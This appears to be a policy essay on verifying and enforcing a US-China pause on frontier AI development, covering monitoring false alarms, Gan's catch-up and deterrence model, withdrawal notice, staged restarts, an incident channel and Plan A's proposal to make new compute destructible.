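The published tests show how quickly false alarms could add up. If the site meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated evaluated every five-minute recording separately, an innocent data center would set it off about three times a day. They therefore combine many recordings before raising an alarm, which makes false alarms much rarer but detection slower. Kimpson's single-chip test produced one false alarm, which is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of chips together. However, a new service that the inspectors had not yet recorded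 would also set off thousands of chips together.

Engineers can make a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more breakouts. How many of each to accept is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests while the United States asked for seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

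Another check would often help more than a better monitor. In the example, a check that finds nothing lowers the chance of a breakout in a crisis from 67 percent to 17 percent, well below the threshold for open attack. It must be a different kind of check, because a single batch job could set off two power meters at once. Having an inspector read the code would be a good choice, but if travel and reading took three days, a fifth of the 14.5-day run would be over before the inspector could report.

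## How long a state would have to respond

A state that discovered a breakout might still have time to respond after the first training run. If the cheating state started well behind, it might need many runs, and many experiments between them, before it gained anything its rival could not undo. The response window lasts until that point, minus the time the rival needs to carry out its response.

In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how long a state would have to respond. In Gan's model, two countries agree to stop improving their AI for three years while continuing safety research. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the other, the leader. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart its own development before the follower catches up.

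### Catching up with a country that has stopped

The follower can advance through its own research, which moves it forward at a speed *a*. It can also copy the leader, for example by stealing its methods or by distillation, which means training on the answers of the leader's models. Gan calls all such copying diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower draws level after

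T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here T* is the catch-up time in months, and ln is the natural logarithm. *u* is the ratio between the speed of copying and the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 30 units and that the follower covers 1 unit a month through its own research and, at first, another 4 by copying. At 5 units a month, the follower appears to be six months behind, which is its raw lag. But copying slows down as less remains to copy. It adds only 2 units a month when half the gap is left, and almost nothing near the end. The formula gives a catch-up time of 12.1 months, about twice the raw lag. The follower covers the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the rest.

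The real inputs are also guesses, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. To fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, Gan has to attribute 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to copying, a share nobody has measured. This implies that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could achieve with 1.7 percent of its compute. That seems low for China, and if Chinese laboratories can do more on their own, the window is shorter.

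### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, a government that cheated could do its own research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Copying would go no faster, since the gap between the two countries' AI would be the same as before.

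In the invented example, the follower's own research would speed up from 1 unit a month to 2 and then to 4. The table compares the resulting catch-up times with those from the full model, which also includes compute that arrives during the breakout and AI that speeds up AI research.

| When the breakout begins | Simple formula, invented numbers | Gan's full model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.1 months | 12 months |
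| After one year | 8.2 months | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 5.2 months | 5.74 months |

An official who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap on all three dates, even though the time to respond had halved. Inspection standards can go out of date in the same way. Inspectors who could find any breakout within ten months would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year later they would be more than a month too late.

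The AI Futures Project calls the compute that builds up during an agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. The armies of 1914 had no close equivalent, since a country that postponed mobilization for a year could not then call up its reservists in half the time.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

To find out when a country would gain by cheating, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1, as in a race.

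Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window of *w* months is then e^(−mw), and a cheating country can expect

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This is no better than the 2.5 from complying if e^(−mw) is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

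m ≥ ξ / w

where *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat, and equals 0.383 for these payoffs. If the window halves, inspectors have to work twice as fast.

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that value, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would find only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter cheating under these payoffs, because a country that cheats stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5.

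Monitoring also takes money and effort, which the model sets at 27*m* for each country. Before subtracting this, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. That much monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383 / (1.5 / 27), or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24, an agreement with enough monitoring to deter a breakout would be worth only 0.7 to each country, less than the 1 it could get by racing.

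The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

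In the last row the follower is still six months behind, but it catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it has more compute than the leader had when it did the same six months of work. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could still begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much, since the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

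This kind of deterrence might not reassure a government, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formula, a government that wanted a 90 percent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months would need an *m* of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. Minimum monitoring works only if the rival's leaders weigh the odds as the model assumes, and in 1914 Bethmann accepted worse odds than he needed to.

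### What the result depends on

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative. They are based partly on values of 1 for survival and 4 for strategic control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of either number. If the leader expected to end a race with 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from complying, and the agreement could hold only until month 2.9.

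The payoffs also assume that a race would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 80 percent in the scenario behind the model. With the higher figure, a leader that discovered a breakout at the start of the pause would rather let the follower go ahead than join a race that would probably destroy both. Its threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4. The model also leaves out false alarms, so its leader can be sure that any breakout it detects is real.

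The largest doubt is about what the follower gains by catching up. Suppose it cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If the winner is whoever builds that AI first, the breakout has achieved nothing. Gan acknowledges that the result applies to a world in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it before either side built such AI.

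A breakout by the leader would be harder to dismiss, because the leader would already be ahead. The main example assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortens that window as well, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4. The follower may therefore have more reason to be nervous, as Germany's generals were about Russia's growing army.

### Keeping rivals years away from danger

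Negotiators could decide how much time they want to respond to a violation, then set limits that provide it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb so that other governments could react if it broke the deal. A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same principle to AI. It aims for limits under which a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to AI that could improve itself without human help or carry out an attack with biological weapons.

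The extra years are a margin for error. Uranium enrichment proceeds at a fairly predictable rate, but each advance in AI can speed up the next, so any estimate could be badly wrong. The proposal's author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

This margin would be hard to secure. The author thinks self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze alone would already be too late to provide the margin. Governments would have to destroy the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6, or cut the number of chips anyone may hold. MIRI's draft, by comparison, would leave existing models in use.

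A target of three years would also erode if compute kept growing. Suppose, as in Gan's model, that the speed of research doubles every year, and that a breakout on the first day would take three years. A breakout that begins *d* years into the pause then takes *t* years, where

2^d × (2^t − 1) = 2^3 − 1 = 7

After one year of the pause, *t* is about 26 months. It falls to between 17 and 18 months after two years and to 11 months after three. To keep *t* at three years, negotiators would have to cap the number of chips or keep lowering the permitted level of AI.

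### How far behind China is

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models about equal to American ones released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had put the lag at six to ten months.

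The American government's testing center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the center probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could reach nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies had made distillation harder.

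Some of these figures are compatible. A small difference in test scores can take months to close, and the results depend on which tests are used. The figures also cover only models that companies have released, so they provide little evidence about a secret project.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that estimates of the current gap also don't answer the most relevant question, which is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They distinguish what China achieves with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. This is roughly the distinction between *a* and *δ* in Gan's formula. In Gan's model, better security that halved the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time by only about three months, from 12 months to 14.9.

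### Whether a short lead would decide anything

According to the Stanford report, American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. Neither government appears to have gained a decisive advantage from being ahead, so a lead of a few months seems to decide little at current levels of AI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, Beijing may see less to gain from a short lead than Washington fears.

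A lead of the same length could matter much more later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* estimates that AI's abilities double about every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity, so a six-month lead is now worth roughly one doubling. Progress would be less even once AI did most of the research. Gan assumes that AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in every field. On that path, about 10 percent of the progress would come in the first six months and about 70 percent in the last six. If countries paused late in this process, a few months of secret work could give one of them a very large lead.

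The 18-month estimate is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. At the slow end, a rival could be several months late and lose little. Even at the fast end, Fearon's doubts about whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent would apply.

### How months could become days

In 1914 Germany gave Russia 12 hours to answer its ultimatum. In Gan's model, the leader would have 1.22 months, or about 37 days, to respond even if the follower had equal compute and broke out two years into a pause. That is as long as the period between the assassination in Sarajevo and Britain's entry into the war. A government that used its time well would be under far less pressure than the ministers of 1914.

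A state might not learn of a breakout until most of its time to respond had gone. The table uses invented delays of 170 days before anyone notices the breakout, 40 more for inspectors to confirm it, and 45 for the leader to restart. The windows are the same as in the main example.

| When the breakout begins | Window | Total delay | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 365 days | 255 days | 110 days |
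| After one year | 262 days | 255 days | 7 days |
| After two years | 175 days | 255 days | None; the response comes 80 days late |

The same inspectors, working at the same speed, would give their leaders more than three months to respond at the start of the pause, but only a week if the breakout came a year later. Inspectors would find some breakouts late just by chance. With the minimum monitoring for a 12-month window, about one in 14 of the breakouts they found in time would surface in the final month.

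The agreement could also collapse openly, which may be the more likely danger. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by a contributor to Plan A, cites a colleague's estimate that such an agreement has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years. The contributor puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force a response, at about 20 percent. Auditors would make it hard to hide many chips, so a breakout would tend to be either secret and slow or open and fast.

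**Decisions could use up whatever time remained.** Leaders might be as slow to admit a violation as Kay, the former weapons inspector, expected. One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A complains that it details how the two countries would make their computers visible to each other but contains no procedures for making decisions. If officials had to invent these procedures after an alarm, they could easily lose weeks.

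Fear could shorten the time further, because nobody would know exactly when it ran out. Gan's estimates for the start of a pause range from 4.4 to 12 months, depending on how much compute the follower has. If inspectors proved that a breakout had begun about four months earlier, a government that believed the longer estimate would think it had eight months left, while one that believed the shorter would think it had less than two weeks. A government that thought being overtaken would be permanent would have a strong reason to act on the shorter estimate.

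In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that American unease about the country's lead over China is more psychological than technical. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that more was always better. Tests had repeatedly shown Chinese models behind, yet many people still worried that China had some hidden advantage the tests had missed. American officials who think this way could treat a gap of many months as an emergency on the day they learned of a breakout.

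## Agreement terms meant to give leaders more time

An agreement's terms can affect how much officials lose by taking a week to check for a hidden advantage, though they can't stop officials from fearing one. The terms are useful in a crisis only if they ease at least one of the three pressures that people blame for July 1914: the gain from moving first, the lack of smaller steps and the danger of stopping halfway. A term that eases one pressure may do nothing for the other two, or make them worse.

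### Advance notice of military movements

During the Cold War, NATO governments worried that the Soviet army would use an exercise as cover for an attack, since troops gather for both in much the same way. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to announce maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, but compliance was largely voluntary. In September 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to stricter rules at a conference in Stockholm.

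Under the Stockholm Document, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also had to invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. It could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed the exercise in a calendar the previous November, and one of more than 75,000 only if it had announced the exercise a year before that. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of a request. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

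These rules could not prevent an attack, but they helped neighboring governments interpret a troop buildup. An exercise announced a year ahead was probably just an exercise. Assembling 50,000 troops without notice was itself a violation, so other governments could protest without first proving what the troops were for. Berlin had no such rules to judge by when it heard about Russian trains and guarded bridges in July 1914.

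The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990. Later versions lowered the threshold for advance notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and states could demand an explanation of unusual military activity within 48 hours. But exercises remained exempt from advance notice if the troops involved weren't told beforehand. In February 2014 Russia held a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask about the Russian army on its border. Russia didn't answer, stayed away from the meeting that followed and invaded on the 24th. Russia's silence was a useful warning, but the procedure gave Ukraine no extra time.

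An AI agreement could require similar notice before an operator moved many chips to a different kind of work. Forty-two days is nearly three times as long as the 14.5-day training run calculated earlier. Notice would also make a larger share of alarms real. In the earlier example of an ordinary week, the monitor raised about 59 alarms for every 1,000 shifts, and only 9 were real. If operators announced 90 percent of the innocent shifts and inspectors confirmed them, the monitor would raise about 14 alarms over unannounced shifts, 9 of them real. A government would have far fewer false alarms to deal with, though it would have more reason to act on each remaining alarm. An exemption for surprise drills would undo much of the benefit of notice.

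### Notice before leaving an AI agreement

Most arms control treaties let a member leave after a period of notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits training compute. Finke considers a case where a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The notice period should be short enough for members to leave and stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center would take 12 months to build, but Finke chose four months because the fastest one completed so far took about that long.

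That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

| Treaty | Notice | What a member did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and began designing battleships far above the treaty's limits before they expired |
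| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect and left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing |

(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text says three.)

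North Korea's 1993 notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave diplomats time to persuade it to stay. When it did leave in 2003, however, it claimed that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. An AI agreement would need a rule requiring any country that suspends its withdrawal to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

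Finke's four-month notice period suits a country that still has to build a data center. Under a halt like MIRI's, members would keep their chips, so construction wouldn't delay them. Unless the terms forbade it, a departing state could spend the four months bringing back its engineers, restoring old models and connecting its clusters. It could then start a large training run the day its notice expired and finish about two weeks later. Finke sees a similar problem with a fixed end date, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare for that day.

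Even so, notice could give a rival much more time to respond. In the earlier example of a breakout two years into a pause, the leader responded 80 days late, partly because its inspectors took 210 days to find and confirm the breakout. If the follower had given 120 days' notice and kept to the limits until the notice period ended, the leader would have had about 250 days to decide. Preparation by the follower during that period would shorten this time. A government planning a secret breakout would give no notice.

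A notice period before withdrawal also sets a deadline for anyone who wants to stop the restart by force. A rival government would know when the inspectors were due to leave, and its saboteurs might expect to lose their access after that. Negotiators could reduce the pressure to act before the deadline by keeping the limits and inspections in force until the last day and letting every other member restart on the same day. The departing state would then gain no head start, but its notice would in effect set the start date for a race.

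### Restarting in agreed steps

A state that wants more AI progress may not need to leave the agreement if it lets members restart in stages. Finke envisions a series of gradual increases in the training limit, and in Plan A both countries raise their capability ceiling together. Russia's ministers in 1914 had no safe step smaller than general mobilization. A schedule of agreed steps would let a nervous government ask for a limited increase.

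A limit on the size of a training run would give little warning by itself. At the speeds used earlier, a million chips would reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and a limit of 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. Limiting how many chips may work together would help more. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four years for the run that a million could finish in 14.5 days. A government could therefore accept its rival's first step without much fear, because the rival would have to lay new cables to cheat quickly, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing.

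When one side takes a step, the agreement should allow but not require the other to take it at the same time, so that the other side loses nothing by not having gone first. The Franco-Russian convention of 1892 obliged both allies to mobilize at once if Germany did, and a similar rule in an AI agreement could move both countries to the next step on the schedule when one would rather stop.

Equal steps might not have equal effects, since the same chips are more useful to whoever has better training methods. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the real obstacle to a deal is how the gains would be divided. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, and Washington would probably refuse one that let China catch up. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can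 reverse.

Somebody also has to decide when the next step is safe. Finke would give a new organization five years to propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members still disagreed, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Ending it risks a full restart on a date everyone knows in advance. Finke also warns against relying on a period without AI accidents, because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

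Rivals would also need a way to go back down the schedule. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin checkpoint for about 16 hours. Then a Soviet tank backed up a few meters, an American tank did the same, and the rest withdrew in turn. Two countries that had begun to restart could similarly stop training at the same hour, lock the partly trained models in storage that neither could open alone, and disconnect their clusters in stages. This would be harder to verify than a tank's visible retreat, because nobody can prove that a government has kept no copy of a model. A joint halt would therefore be easiest early on, before training had produced much worth copying.

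### The US-China incident channel

A crisis channel can slow leaders down, but mistaken messages sent through it can also mislead them. In July 1914 the monarchs and ambassadors could reach one another within hours by telegraph. The Kaiser's appeal led the Tsar to withdraw general mobilization for most of a day. Three days later, a mistaken telegram from London led the Kaiser to think he could send his whole army east.

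The United States and China began setting up a channel for AI in 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The two governments also agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

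In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established but the incident channel, which is meant for prompt warnings about serious incidents, was still being prepared. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The governments would still have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government that moved its chips from serving customers to training AI would have caused neither. The channel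 could help with a restart only if the two countries extended it to cover large changes in how they use their chips.

Leaders may also lack the facts to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Either government might honestly deny something one of its companies was doing, and its rival could take the denial for a lie.

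A denial without evidence is unconvincing even if it is honest, as the Russian war minister's misleading assurances showed in July 1914. It would be more convincing to identify which clusters had changed their work and invite inspectors to look. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can produce.

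### Destroying new compute if the agreement collapses

Plan A tries to remove the advantage of moving first by making each country's new chips easy for the other to destroy. It lets both countries keep adding chips, partly so that they have enough computing power for safer but less efficient training methods. Its planners also think chips are easier to guard than ideas. But the extra chips, the "dry tinder" described earlier, would make any race that followed the agreement's collapse much faster.

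The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that neither country could defend them against the other. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. If the deal broke down, the new data centers would be lost, and each country would fall back on a reserve of chips in "cold storage". The two reserves would be in roughly the same proportion as the countries' chip stocks before the deal.

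The planners expect each country to destroy its own data centers as it leaves, to keep the other from seizing them. They chose sites near the rival country because they think that at more distant sites the two countries would either fight over the data centers or leave them running.

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, explains why this threat matters so much in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI-driven progress about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

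A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. Gan's milder assumption, that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, would give about 36 days in 2033 and four days in 2040.

A breakout would gain either government very little if both were sure that the new chips would be lost, but Forethought doubts that they could be. Inspectors might take days to notice, and by then the cheating state could have copied its new model to a safe place, disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to hold the sites.

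The greater doubt is whether the victim would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, a government might hold back from punishing a cheat because it would lose its own data centers, just as the prospect of losing its own cities keeps a government from launching a nuclear attack. To keep the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, and it would expect to lose its own. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

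China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent. After the destruction, China would have 8 percent and the United States 80 percent. If the United States cheated, a Chinese leader might prefer to race with the chips China had.

### Whether the switches would create a new reason to act first

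Other critics worry that governments would be too quick to use the switches. The critic who faulted the AI Futures Project's plan for lacking decision procedures asked whether the world would have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would gladly adopt a better structure. He thought openness combined with the threat of destruction would already improve on the present situation.

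The critic answered that a government could use its switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might shut down everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be less clear than a missile on radar, since it might come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. The worry about misuse is compatible with Forethought's, because a government could be unwilling to ruin its own industry to enforce a treaty but willing to do so to ruin its rival's.

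Friedman thinks data centers vulnerable to a rival would invite preemption, seizure or hasty destruction after a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive an attack. The comparison needs some care. A government could not save its own chips by destroying its rival's first, because the rival could still stop sending its messages.

With a hundred million chips instead of a million, the earlier 14.5-day training run would take about three and a half hours, if all the chips could work together. A government that expected to lose its chips the next day could train a forbidden model overnight and send a copy home. That would give it a new reason to act first, and the reason would grow stronger every year as compute grew.

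If each message from a rival kept a country's chips running for a day, a country that cheated could keep using them for up to a day after the rival stopped sending messages. Requiring a new message every hour would leave the cheat much less time, but a broken cable could then halt a large part of a country's economy.

Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but nobody could take back a mistake. In the earlier example, an alarm in an ordinary week had a 15 percent chance of being real. A system that acted on the first such alarm would usually destroy the data centers of a state that had done nothing wrong.

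The switches might be more useful for a temporary halt, because a chip that has stopped for lack of a message can start again, unlike one that has been bombed. An agreement could let either government halt both countries' new chips for, say, three days while inspectors investigated. Stopping the accuser's chips too should discourage frivolous accusations. Leaders would also have an option stronger than a protest but short of an attack. The halt would work only if the cheating country had not already disabled the mechanism, and it would not affect chips in secret projects.

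Third countries complicate these terms. Forethought notes that if Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within China's reach but not America's, so Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy them. Séb Krier, a former British government official, also asked whether the rest of the world would watch peacefully while Mongolia and Canada became hostages. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that race dynamics would be "much better and more manageable" because countries would have mechanisms for slowing down together. That is a reason to want an agreement, but it does not explain why Mongolia or Canada would accept being hostages.

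Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, at least at first, in which governments would stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. They could add chips later if that proved safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. A freeze would also prevent compute growth from shortening the response window, and it would not depend on anyone's willingness to wreck their own economy. Its main drawback, in Forethought's view, is that adding chips is probably a safer way to improve AI. With more chips, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas better methods may lead to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Better methods are also likely to leak to secret projects, though tighter security could partly prevent that.
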